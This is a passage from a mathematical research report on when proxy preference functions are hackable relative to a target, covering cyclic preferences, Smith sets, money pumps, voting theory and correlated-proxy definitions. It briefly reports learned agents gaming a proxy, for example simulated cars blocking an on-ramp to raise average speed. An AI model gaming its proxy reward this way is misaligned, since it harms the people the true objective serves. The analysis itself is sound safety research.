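If there is one prompt and each of n policies always gives its own distinct response, comparing two policies means comparing two responses. The proxy and target are then hackable only if they disagree about the winner of some pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a preference function can set the margin for each one independently. A reward function has only n − 1 free differences, because the difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c.

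Suppose the target ranks the n policies strictly. For each pair, an unhackable preference function can keep the target's preference or tie the two policies, which gives 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possibilities. An unhackable reward function can only merge neighbors in the ranking, which gives 2^(n − 1). Both counts include the target's own ranking and complete indifference, and ignore the sizes of margins.

| Policies | Free reward differences | Unhackable rewards | Free margins | Unhackable preference functions |
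|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 64 |
| 10 | 9 | 512 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |

With three or more policies, a preference function can turn any one strict preference into a tie without changing the others. If the target ranks a above b and b above c, no reward can tie a with c and keep the other two preferences, but a preference function can. It can also tie a with b and b with c while still ranking a above c, as a judge who notices only large differences might.

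Skalse and colleagues draw a diagram that links every unhackable pair of orderings of three policies. Rewards can produce 13 orderings, counting those with ties. Preference functions can produce 27 patterns: the same 13, two cycles, and 12 more in which ties or strict preferences are not transitive.

None of the unhackable proxies counted in the table contains a strict cycle. Every strict preference in such a proxy matches one in the target, so a cycle in the proxy would also be a cycle in the target, which has none because it is a strict ranking. A cyclic proxy is therefore always hackable with a strictly ranked target and, by symmetry, a strictly ranked proxy is always hackable with a cyclic target.

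Margin sizes don't matter on this kind of set. A judge who always reports the majority's verdict is hackable with the crowd over all stochastic policies, but here the two are equivalent. A Bradley-Terry judge with half the target's rewards is also equivalent to the target, and a judge who declares a tie when the majority is small is unhackable with the target.

With several prompts, the sizes of reward differences matter again, even if every policy is deterministic. In the earlier two-prompt example, policies A and B each gave the good response to a different prompt. The proxy and target ranked the responses to each prompt the same way but ranked the two policies differently.

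### Policies that share responses

Margins are more constrained when some policies are mixtures of others, because a mixture's margin is the average of the margins of its parts. Suppose there is a single prompt, d of the policies have linearly independent probability distributions, and the other policies are weighted sums of these d. Then d(d − 1)/2 margins and d − 1 reward differences are free. If the policies lie on one line, d = 2 and only one margin is free, so every non-trivial preference function either agrees with the target on every contest or reverses every one. This matches the exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found for rewards.

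The cleaning robot has eight deterministic policies and therefore 28 pairs, but the number of free margins depends on how the judge compares policies. If the judge compares two policies one room at a time, treating each room as a prompt with the responses "clean" and "skip", there are only three free margins, one per room. A policy's total margin is the sum over rooms, so every such preference function is equivalent to a reward on this set. The earlier results for the robot therefore still apply.

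Skalse and colleagues note that a reward that ties "clean everything" with "clean everything but the attic" must assign zero value to the attic. It therefore also ties three other pairs of policies, which they picture as flattening a cube into a square. A judge who compares the finished houses as wholes has 28 free margins, one for each pair of houses, and can tie that one pair without tying any other.

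The form of the comparison matters in sequential tasks too. In the two-state environment from the 2022 paper, the agent's action determines the next state, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. A reward function there can set only two differences between policy values independently, and it can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. A judge that compares whole trajectories, with their starting states drawn independently, can produce all 24 rankings and 40 further strict patterns that contain cycles. This is because three of the policies each produce a trajectory that no other policy produces, which makes the four trajectory distributions linearly independent and allows all six pairwise margins between policies to be set independently.

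### Simplification without equal-value classes

A simplification only turns strict preferences into ties. Its definition is the same for preference functions, except that a contest between two policies replaces each comparison of returns. The test in Theorem 3 is harder to extend, because it begins by sorting policies into classes with equal return. That requires ties to be transitive: if a ties with b and b ties with c, then a must tie with c.

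Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. The even mixture of the three moves ties with each of them, but paper beats rock. Grouping policies by ties would put all four in one class, as if the judge were indifferent between them.

Sorting policies by ties can also give the wrong answer about simplifications. Suppose a ties with b, b ties with c, a beats c, and d beats all three. Sorting puts a, b and c in one class, and the old test then gives D' = 2 and D = 3, implying that no non-trivial simplification exists. But a proxy that ties a, b and c and keeps d on top is a non-trivial simplification.

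The replacement test uses margins directly. E is the set of margin functions that judges could produce on the policy set and that are zero wherever the target's margin is zero.

**Theorem.** On a finite policy set, the target has a non-trivial simplification if and only if E has dimension at least two.

1. E is a linear space, since adding or scaling its members preserves the required zeros. (If a margin becomes too large for a probability, one can shrink the whole function without changing any winner.) The target A belongs to E, and so does every simplification of it, because a simplification keeps the target's ties.
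2. If E has dimension zero, A is trivial and there is nothing to simplify. If E has dimension one, all its members are multiples of A. Positive multiples are equivalent to A, negative multiples reverse it, and zero is trivial, so none is a non-trivial simplification.
3. If E has dimension at least two, it contains some B that is not a multiple of A. The functions A cos θ + B sin θ, for θ from 0 to π, form a path from A to −A that never passes through zero.
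4. Each strict preference in A reverses by the end of the path, and must pass through a tie before it does. The policy set is finite, so there is a first point at which one or more of these preferences become ties. The function at that point has reversed nothing, has kept the old ties and is not zero. It is a non-trivial simplification.

If the proxy may break the target's ties, the same path can run through the space of all margin functions on the policy set. A non-trivial target therefore has a non-trivial, inequivalent unhackable proxy if and only if this larger space has dimension at least two. This result is the counterpart of the corrected Theorem 2.

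When each policy always gives the same response and no two policies share one, the dimension of E is the number of strict preferences in the target. Two strict preferences are therefore enough for a non-trivial simplification. In the earlier example, where a, b and c had target rewards of 1, 1 and 0, no reward function was a non-trivial simplification of the target. But a preference function that ties a with b and b with c, while still preferring a to c, is one.

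The new test gives the same result as the old one for rewards, where the margin between two policies is the difference in their returns. D numbers determine all these differences, where D is the dimension of the smallest affine space containing the visit counts. Each of the D' independent ties reduces the dimension by one, so E has dimension D − D'. The new test requires this dimension to be at least two, which gives D' ≤ D − 2.

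Adding a policy can remove every non-trivial simplification. In rock-paper-scissors with only the three pure moves, E has dimension three, and a proxy can turn any one of the three strict preferences into a tie. Suppose we add the even mixture, which ties with every move. Rock keeps its tie with the mixture only if its loss to paper is as large as its win over scissors. The same condition for paper makes all three margins equal, so E has dimension one and no non-trivial simplification remains. Some proxies that break the new ties are still unhackable, such as one that ties rock with scissors and keeps the other two preferences.

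### Scalar proxies for a cyclic target

Developers often train on a reward model even though the preferences behind it may contain cycles. Such a proxy is unhackable on a finite set of policies if it gives π at least as high a return as π' whenever the target ranks π above π'.

Suppose the target prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. An unhackable reward r̃ must satisfy r̃(a) ≥ r̃(b) ≥ r̃(c) ≥ r̃(a), so all three rewards are equal. The same argument applies to a cycle of any length.

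Two policies are in the same cycle-connected group if a chain of strict target preferences leads from one to the other and another chain leads back. A policy that is on no cycle forms a group by itself. A scalar proxy is unhackable with the target exactly when

- it gives every policy in a group the same value;
- it never gives a group a lower value than another group if a member of the first beats a member of the second.

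These conditions are necessary by the argument above, and they are sufficient because every strict target preference is either within a group or between two groups.

If each policy gives a different response, a reward can assign any value to each response. A non-trivial unhackable reward then exists if and only if there are at least two groups. One such reward gives 1 to every response in a group that no outside response beats, and 0 to all other responses. Such a group exists because there are finitely many groups, and if every group were beaten by an outside response, some of them would form one larger cycle.

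Rock, paper, scissors and their even mixture show why the condition on responses matters. The mixture ties with every move, so these four policies form two groups, the three moves and the mixture. A reward that gives the three moves the same value must give their mixture that value too, so only a trivial reward is unhackable.

Liu and colleagues proved that a reward can match every strict preference only if there is no cycle. The requirement here is weaker, since the reward only has to avoid contradicting any preference. With three responses and no ties, a cycle puts all three in one group, so even this requirement allows only constant rewards. In their simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses gave a cycle. That figure treats all divisions as equally likely, so it is not an estimate for real labelers.

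When there are no ties, any cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members and begins a, b, c, so that a beats b and b beats c. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle of three. If a beats c, skipping b gives a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest. Checking triples is therefore enough to tell whether any group has more than one member, but not whether all the policies belong to one group.

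### The Smith set

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of options whose members each beat every option outside the group. If one option beats every other, the Smith set contains only that option.

Without ties, the cycle-connected groups form a single ranking. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier theorem that the responses divide in exactly one way into ordered groups. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. The top group is the Smith set. A non-trivial unhackable reward therefore exists only if the Smith set excludes at least one response.

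With k groups, an unhackable reward can separate or merge each neighboring pair, giving 2^(k−1) orderings. The most informative such reward gives each group a different value. It can steer training toward the Smith set but cannot rank the policies within that set.

When ties are allowed, the Smith set can contain several policies even if there are no cycles. Suppose a beats c and b ties with both. The Smith set contains all three policies, because no smaller set beats every policy outside it. But there are no cycles, so each policy is its own group, and the reward that ranks a above b and b above c is unhackable.

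An unhackable reward can single out one best response only if no other response beats it. Without ties, that response must beat all the others. Liu and colleagues study how often this happens when each labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses, with fixed weights that make some responses more likely to be drawn early. If these weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that one response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses n grows. With three labelers, it falls roughly as 1/√n. Real labelers may agree more than this model allows, but making some responses more popular than others doesn't guarantee a single winner when there are many responses.

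A preference function can be hackable and still lead to the Smith set. Shi and colleagues consider games in which the payoff is some function Ψ of the win probability, and ask when every equilibrium policy for the first player uses only responses from the Smith set. They call this Smith consistency. If Ψ is continuous at ½, the condition is

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.

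Halving the rewards of a Bradley-Terry judge satisfies both conditions. The old and new judges have the same Smith set, but the pair is hackable over all stochastic policies if there are at least three different rewards. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not ensure that the probability of preferring one response to another and the probability of the reverse preference sum to 1. Training on those models could therefore produce responses from outside the Smith set.

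### One policy below a cycle of three

Shi and colleagues use a table of four responses in their proofs, where three responses form a cycle and each of them beats the fourth. The version here uses illustrative numbers, and each policy always gives the same response. Each cell shows the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| Policy | against a | against b | against c | against d |
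|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The target has two groups, {a, b, c} and {d}, and the first is the Smith set. It has six strict preferences and no ties, so 64 patterns of preference are unhackable with it. One of these is equivalent to the target and one is trivial. The other 62 are all simplifications.

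A reward has far fewer options. It can order four policies in 75 ways if ties are allowed, but only two of these orderings are unhackable. One gives all four policies the same value, and the other gives a, b and c the same value and d a lower one, so all 24 strict rankings are hackable.

Any strict ranking reverses at least one preference in the cycle. The ranking a, b, c, d reverses only the preference for c over a, so moving from c to a is the only change between these four policies that raises the reward but is worse under the target. The rankings b, c, a, d and c, a, b, d also reverse only one preference. Of the other 21 strict rankings, six reverse two preferences, six reverse three, six reverse four and three reverse five. Each place that d moves up the ranking adds one reversal.

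If the single policy is above the cycle instead, the unhackable reward is more useful. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one response beats the three members of a cycle with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A reward of 1 for that response and 0 for the others is unhackable and identifies the best one. In the table above, the non-trivial unhackable reward only steers training away from d.

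Because the margins within the cycle are equal, a fitted Bradley-Terry reward gives this safe ordering only if a, b and c are equally common in the training data. The reward ranks responses by their average win rates against that data, as Munos and colleagues' result implies. If all four responses are equally common, a, b and c each average 0.6 and d averages 0.2, so the reward is unhackable. But if a makes up 40% of the data and the others 20% each, the averages become 0.58 for a, 0.56 for b and 0.60 for c. The reward then ranks c above b, although the target prefers b to c.

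Even that reward is safe only on the finite set. Suppose the reward is 1 for a, b and c and 0 for d, and the available policies also include one that gives a 95% of the time and d 5% of the time. This mixture has an expected reward of 0.95, while always giving b has an expected reward of 1. But the mixture beats b with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575. Moving from the mixture to b therefore raises the reward but is worse under the target. The same is true for any mixture of a and d that gives d less than 20% of the time.

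## What "optimizing the proxy" means when preferences are cyclic

The restated definition compares two policies, but training passes through many. With rewards the difference is harmless, because returns are transitive. If preferences can cycle, "optimizing the proxy lowers true value" has three possible readings:

- One step: some policy beats another under the proxy and loses to it under the target.
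- Path: in some chain of policies, each beats the one before it under the proxy, but the last loses to the first under the target.
- Endpoints: there is such a chain, and its last policy also beats its first under the proxy.

The restated definition is the one-step reading. A hacked step is a chain of two policies, so it also satisfies the other two readings. If a chain satisfies the endpoint reading, switching directly from its first policy to its last is a hacked step. The same proxies are therefore hackable under the one-step and endpoint readings, with or without cycles. If the proxy is transitive, the path reading gives the same result, by the same argument as for rewards. The path reading can differ from the other two only when the proxy is cyclic.

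Even when the proxy is transitive, a training run can count as a hack by some criteria and not others. Suppose the target prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, while the proxy is a reward of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Training moves from c to b and then to a. Each step is an improvement under both the proxy and the target, but the target prefers the starting policy c to the final policy a. The run is a hack by its path and by its endpoints but not by its individual steps, so a developer looking for the step where it went wrong won't find one.

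### A judge that is hackable with itself

Now suppose the proxy and the target are the same cyclic preference. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three equally common types of people. With the responses relabeled, the first type always prefers a to b, the second b to c, and the third c to a. Each type is indifferent on the other two pairs, and indifference counts as a coin toss. A randomly chosen person therefore prefers a to b with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the same holds for b over c and c over a.

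Training again moves from c to b to a, and each new policy beats the previous one two thirds of the time. No single step can be a hack, because the proxy and target are identical. But a beats c only one third of the time, so on the path reading this preference function is hackable with respect to itself. On the endpoint reading it is not, because a loses to c under the proxy too.

At each step, some people in this population favor the change and the rest are indifferent. Yet the two steps together make a change that a third of the population opposes and nobody favors.

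More generally, a preference function is path-hackable with itself on a policy set if and only if it has a cycle there. If each policy in a chain improves on the one before it and the last loses to the first, the chain is a cycle. Conversely, following any cycle upward and stopping one step before returning to the start gives such a chain. A proxy with a cycle is also path-hackable with any target that strictly prefers one member of the cycle to another, because improving steps lead from each member to every other.

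Under the path reading, the verdict on a run also depends on when it stops. A run that starts at c reaches a better policy than c after one step, a worse one than c after two, and c again after three.

Mossel (2020) calculates in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* that if many voters each rank three options at random, majority preferences cycle with probability about 0.088. On that assumption, about one crowd in eleven would be path-hackable with itself over three fixed responses. Self-hacking is much more common over randomized policies, as the four-response example below shows.

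### Three steps in rock-paper-scissors

Picture the policies for rock-paper-scissors as points in a triangle, with one move at each corner and the uniform policy at the center. The uniform policy ties with everything, so only displacements from the center affect the margin. If d and e are the displacements of π and π', then

πᵀAπ' = dᵀAe = (√3/2) |d| |e| sin θ,

where θ is the angle from π' to π, measured in the direction that runs from rock to paper to scissors. For example, rock and paper each lie √(2/3) from the center and are 120° apart, which gives paper its margin of ½. So π beats π' exactly when π is less than half a turn ahead. Distance from the center changes the size of the win but not the winner.

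Let φ be the angle from a starting policy to a destination, measured the same way.

- If φ is between 0° and 180°, the destination beats the start directly.
- If φ is at least 180° but less than 360°, an intermediate policy halfway around gives two improving steps.
- If both policies lie in the same direction from the center, three steps of 120° make a full turn.

Training by strict improvements can therefore get from any non-uniform policy to any other in at most three steps, but it can neither reach nor leave the uniform policy.

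Suppose training starts from a policy that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Counting a tie as half a win, no opponent beats this policy more than 55% of the time. Always playing paper beats it 55% of the time, and always playing scissors beats always playing paper every time. If training switches to paper and then to scissors, each new policy beats the one before it, but the worst-case score falls from 0.45 to 0, and the final policy loses to the starting policy 55% of the time.

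A rock-paper-scissors proxy is therefore path-hackable with every non-trivial target. If the target ranks one non-uniform policy strictly above another, a series of steps, each an improvement under the proxy, leads from the higher-ranked policy to the lower-ranked one.

The margins need not be equal. In any cycle of three responses, the minimax winner gives each response positive probability and ties with every policy. It can therefore serve as the center, and only the constant in the formula changes. If the three responses form no cycle and have no ties, the point that ties with everything lies outside the triangle, or infinitely far away when margins are additive. Viewed from that point, all policies lie within half a turn of one another, so the win-rate relation has no cycles.

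### Four responses in perfect order

Because of the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, a judge who ranks four responses perfectly can still be hackable with itself on the path reading. A run can even end at a policy that is plainly worse than its start. Suppose the judge always picks the better of two responses, with a best and d worst. In this example, worked out here, each policy beats the one in the row above:

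| Policy | Win rate against the previous policy |
|---|---|
| 60% a, 40% d | (start) |
| 40% a, 60% c | 52% |
| always b | 60% |
| 55% a, 45% d | 55% |

The last policy is the same as the first, except that five percentage points of probability have moved from the best response to the worst. The first policy dominates the last, so the run would not look like progress against any opponent.

How far can such chains go? With four responses, the answer depends on the quantity

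A(a, b)A(c, d) − A(a, c)A(b, d) + A(a, d)A(b, c).

**Theorem.** If this quantity is not zero, improving steps lead from any policy that gives all four responses positive probability to any other such policy.

1. Take such a policy π. The determinant of A is the square of the quantity above, so A is invertible and π does not tie with every policy. A small change to π has three independent directions, and the changes that leave the new policy tied with π form a plane.
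2. For two changes d and e in that plane, π + d has a margin of dᵀAe over π + e. On a plane, this is again a constant times |d||e| sin θ.
3. The constant is not zero. Otherwise π and two directions spanning the plane would be three independent vectors with zero margins against one another, which is impossible for an invertible 4 × 4 matrix. The policies in the plane therefore cycle around π just as in rock-paper-scissors.
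4. The planes at neighboring policies twist relative to one another, so they do not join up into surfaces. Chow's theorem, a result in geometry, then says that one can travel between any two of these policies while always moving within the local plane. Tilting each move slightly turns the ties into narrow wins. The tilt also shifts the end of the route slightly, but one can aim for a policy that the destination beats and make the destination the last step.

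For a judge who never errs, the quantity is ¼. For a Bradley-Terry judge, it is a quarter of the product of the six doubled margins, by an identity due to Issai Schur, so it is nonzero whenever the four rewards are all different. On the path reading, a Bradley-Terry judge with exactly the right rewards is therefore hackable with itself once four responses have different rewards. The quantity is zero when margins are additive, as it should be, because win rates then rank policies by expected return.

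The theorem does not imply that training will follow such a route, and some routes are very long. In the table, the response mixed with a changes from d to c to b and back to d. If q is the probability of d, each such round lowers 1/q by less than 1. Going from 1% d to 50% d this way therefore takes more than 98 rounds, and the margins are tiny at first.

### McKelvey's theorem

Political scientists found the same problem in majority voting. In the standard spatial model, each possible outcome is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers outcomes closer to an ideal point. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) studied this case, and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. Unless some outcome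 is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any outcome to almost any other, including Pareto-dominated outcomes, where some voters prefer an alternative and none object to it.

The path reading replaces the proxy with its transitive closure, which ranks x above y whenever a chain of improvements leads from y to x. McKelvey concluded that the transitive closure of majority preference is unlikely to be a useful way to choose, and the path reading has the same weakness.

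*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains the proof for two dimensions and an odd number of voters. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and r is its radius.

1. If the median lines do not all meet at one point, then for any outcome x, at least one of them has x and the center of the yolk on the same side.
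2. Reflect x through that line. A point just short of the reflection beats x and lies further from the center.
3. Repeating this leads as far out as one likes. But x beats every outcome more than 2r further from the center than itself, so the chain eventually reaches an outcome that loses to x, completing a cycle.

Suppose, for example, that three voters are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from its center. The yolk then has radius 1. Starting at the center and reflecting through each side in turn gives outcomes about 2, 3.5 and 5.3 units from the center. Each outcome beats the one before it by two votes to one, but all three voters prefer the center to the last outcome.

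The analogy with policies is limited. In the spatial model with distance-based preferences and an odd number of voters, majority preference is transitive everywhere if some outcome is unbeaten. Randomized policies always include an unbeaten one, the minimax winner, but in rock-paper-scissors every other policy still belongs to a preference cycle.

McKelvey's result led some theorists to conclude that whoever controls the agenda can obtain any outcome. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, argue that this control is usually weak in practice. Each step can move at most 2r further from the center, so when the yolk is small, reaching an extreme outcome takes many votes and jumps back and forth across the space. Voters must also be willing to switch for a barely noticeable gain. The first limit resembles the 98 rounds above, but it has no counterpart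 in rock-paper-scissors, where one step can lead from a nearly even mix to a single move. Always playing paper beats a policy that plays rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, though only by half a percentage point.

Feld and colleagues also point out that parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo into the final vote, so a proposal must beat the status quo to win. The equivalent in training is to compare the last policy with the first. If the proxy and target are identical, this check catches every case of self-hacking.

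Miller also mentions a restriction that comes from a theorem of Schofield's. If outcomes in two dimensions must change continuously, a chain of majorities essentially cannot leave the Pareto set (the outcomes that are not Pareto dominated). Small steps do not impose a similar limit in rock-paper-scissors, because a policy can circle the center as gradually as one likes while moving outward.

One outcome covers another if it beats that outcome and everything that outcome beats. McKelvey (1983), in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change*, later showed that two-candidate elections, bargaining in small committees and strategic voting in legislatures all lead to outcomes that nothing covers, which lie around a generalized median of the voters. Covering would exclude a response that loses to every member of a cycle, but it does not help within rock-paper-scissors,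 where each non-uniform policy beats those up to half a turn behind it. Two policies in different directions therefore beat different sets, and neither covers the other.

### Money pumps

Philosophers have used the same chain of trades to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). In the version given in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014), Mr. S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (a) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (b), b to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (c), and c to a. He pays his department head $25 to move from c to b and another $25 to move from b to a, and the department head then offers to sell him c.

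The route from c to b to a is the same as in the self-hacking example, with a fee at each step. The four-response example is also a money pump, but the judge loses response quality instead of money. It ends with the policy it started from, except that the policy now gives the worst response more often.

One reply is that Mr. S. could foresee the offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that foresight defeats the standard money pump. Someone who starts with a may know that they will be offered c, then b, then a minus a fee. They can predict that they would accept the third offer, so they refuse the second and keep c.

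But Gustafsson gives another sequence that works even against an agent with foresight. The agent starts with a and can pay a small fee to keep it and end the trading. If they decline, they can take b and stop. If they decline that too, they choose between c and a. They would choose c at the last stage, so they would take b at the second. Knowing this, they prefer a minus the fee to b at the first stage, so they pay.

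A training loop that only compares the current policy with a candidate does not look ahead. It fits what Gustafsson calls myopic choice, where an agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one. According to Levy, McClennen replies that Mr. S. could resolve in advance to avoid any trades that would lead to his exploitation. A developer could likewise save every checkpoint and reject any candidate that loses to an earlier one. Starting from c, training would then stop at b, because a loses to c. This prevents self-hacking, but where training stops depends on where it starts. A run that starts at b stops at a, and one that starts at a stops at c.

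*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that such a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness. It also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

Levy criticizes an earlier argument of Gustafsson's that does not rely on trades. If Mr. S. must choose one of a, b and c, he will prefer some alternative to whatever he picks. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not determine what someone prefers when all three options are available. For policies, a more direct answer is to choose the minimax winner, which no alternative beats. This works only if the developer can deploy a mixture, because among three saved checkpoints that form a cycle, each loses to another.

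### What happens to the familiar plot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a plot in which the proxy keeps rising during training while the true reward rises and then falls. They cite experiments with learned and hand-written rewards in which the true reward suddenly collapsed.

Each curve in such a plot needs a number for every policy, with better policies getting higher numbers. No such numbers exist for a cyclic target, so the plot has no vertical axis for true value. Win rate against a fixed opponent can serve as the axis, but the curve then depends on the opponent. The table shows the earlier run from c to b to a, with every preference in the cycle set to 2/3.

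| Opponent | Start: c | Middle: b | End: a | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always c, the starting policy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | rises, then falls |
| always b | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | rises |
| always a | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | falls, then rises |
| a and c equally often | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | falls |
| all three equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | flat |

The policies and the judge are the same in every row. The run looks like reward hacking when measured against the starting policy, even though the proxy and target are identical, and like steady progress when measured against the middle checkpoint. The worst-case score does not require choosing an opponent, but it is 1/3 at all three checkpoints, so it shows neither progress nor decline.

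If preferences may be cyclic, a table comparing every checkpoint with every other is more informative than a curve of win rates against one reference model, such as GPT-4o in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Such a curve corresponds to a single row of the table. Here the table would show that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which no single curve can show.

If only the proxy is cyclic and the target is a reward, policies can still be ranked by true value. Suppose the target rewards are 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, and training follows the proxy's cycle from c to b to a and back to c. Each new policy beats the previous one two thirds of the time under the proxy, while the target return repeatedly goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. The move from a to c is a hacked step, because c beats a under the proxy but the target return falls from 2 to 0.

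### Verdicts on the three readings

| Reading | Well-defined when preferences cycle? | Do cycles make hacking easier to trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| One step | yes | not over all stochastic policies, where the margins must be proportional either way |
| Path | yes, but the verdict on a run depends on where it stops | yes, a cycle can make even a perfect proxy hackable |
| Endpoints | yes, with the same dependence on where a run stops | no more than on the one-step reading, which classifies the same proxies as hackable |

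The one-step reading is the best of the three for judging a proxy, because a perfect proxy never counts as hackable under it. Under the path reading, almost every judge counts as hackable once randomized policies can mix four different responses, so that reading is little help in judging a particular proxy. But the danger it describes is real when training repeatedly compares new policies with the current one. For a completed run, the endpoint reading is more useful, because the final policy can be worse than the starting one under the target even if no step was hacked.

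## Weaker definitions: a reference policy, an optimum, a margin

Under the strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the opposite order from the target, even if the two policies barely differ or would never arise in training. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is "arguably too strict". They suggest counting a pair only if the true returns differ by more than some ε, or weighting pairs by how likely they are to arise in training. They leave the details to future work.

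The first suggestion carries over easily, because a win rate already has a margin. The second needs a probability distribution over pairs of policies, which a preference function doesn't supply. One simple choice, worked out for this report, is to start from a policy μ and take a small step in a random direction. If θ is the angle between the directions in which the proxy's and the target's margins over μ rise fastest, then a share θ/180° of the steps that improve on μ under the proxy are losses under the target. For the two Bradley-Terry judges used earlier, who prefer a to b with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, θ is about 21° at the uniform policy, so about 12% of the improving steps are hacked.

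Real training steps are not random, and if they follow the direction in which the proxy's margin rises fastest, the target's margin also rises at first whenever θ is below 90°. A probability-weighted definition therefore depends on the training method, whereas the strict definition is designed not to.

### A reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the strict definition too restrictive and set two requirements for a replacement. It should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the target, and it should state how low the true return must fall before the result counts as hacking. Their definition uses a reference policy μ for both:

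- The proxy must have a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that μ visits.
- Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than μ. The proxy is hackable if this happens for at least one policy with the highest possible proxy return.

The first condition excludes the negative of the target reward, which nobody would call a proxy. It also lets the proxy and target rewards differ by any amount in situations that μ never reaches.

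One of their tests uses a highway simulator in which the target is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramp, which kept the highway fast and left other drivers stranded. The true return fell from −2.28 thousand under the reference policy to −57.38 thousand. In a language-model test, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the target, and the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The larger model is an imperfect target, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it too with enough training.

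### The definition in win rates

To restate this for preference functions, use each response's win rate against μ as its reward. Let s(y) be the target's margin for y over μ and s̃(y) the proxy's. The correlation is

ρ = Σ μ(y) s̃(y) s(y) / (σ̃σ),

where σ² is the average of s(y)² over responses drawn from μ, and σ̃² is the same for the proxy. There are no averages to subtract, because μ ties with itself and both margins average zero. Hacking occurs if the optimized policy loses to μ more than half the time under the target.

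The threshold of one half needs no normalization, because every policy wins exactly half the time against itself under any judge. With rewards, a developer has to measure the reference's true return, and adding a constant to the reward changes that return.

Some references leave ρ undefined because σ is zero. This happens when the reference always gives the same response, or when it is a minimax winner of the target, since a minimax winner ties with every response it gives.

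When preferences are cyclic, ρ can also be negative even if the two judges pick the same winner in every pair. Suppose the target prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.95, and c to a with probability 0.8. The proxy has the same preferences with probabilities 0.85, 0.85 and 1. Against a reference that gives each response equally often, the target's win rates for a, b and c are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, while the proxy's are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, so the correlation is −1. This cannot happen with two Bradley-Terry judges who rank the responses alike, because a higher-ranked response then has a higher win rate under both.

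Even when ρ is positive, the definition covers only a policy's contests with μ. If the reference usually plays paper in rock-paper-scissors, always playing scissors does not count as hacking, even though it always loses to rock, which the reference usually beats.

### Which policy counts as optimized?

For a reward function, an optimized policy is one that maximizes expected return, but for a preference function there are at least two candidates. One is the best response to μ, the policy with the highest proxy win rate against the reference. The other is the proxy's minimax winner. Training only against the starting model is meant to find the best response, and self-play is meant to find the minimax winner.

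Whether hacking has occurred can depend on the choice of reference policy. Suppose the proxy prefers a to each of b and c with probability 0.6, and b to c with probability 0.9. The target prefers a to each of b and c with probability 0.8, and c to b with probability 0.6. The table shows each response's win rate against the reference.

| Response | Share of the reference | Proxy win rate | Target win rate |
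|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| b | 10% | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| c | 60% | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The correlation under the reference is about 0.35, so the proxy qualifies. The proxy's best response to the reference is b, because b does so well against c, the reference's most common response. Under the target, b beats the reference only 35% of the time, so choosing b is hacking. The proxy's minimax winner is a, which beats both other responses under the proxy. Under the target, a beats the reference 71% of the time.

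The verdicts swap under a different target. Suppose the target prefers b to a and b to c, each with probability 0.8, and c to a with probability 0.6. The correlation is still positive, but b now beats the reference 77% of the time, while a beats it only 41% of the time. Neither judge's preferences contain a cycle in these examples, so the ambiguity comes from replacing returns with contests. Anyone applying the definition has to specify which optimum the training method aims at.

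### What a positive correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return of any policy that avoids actions the reference never takes. The bound holds for any score attached to single responses, so it also holds for win rates against μ:

(P(π ≻ μ) − ½)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) [ (P̃(π ≻ μ) − ½)/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ].

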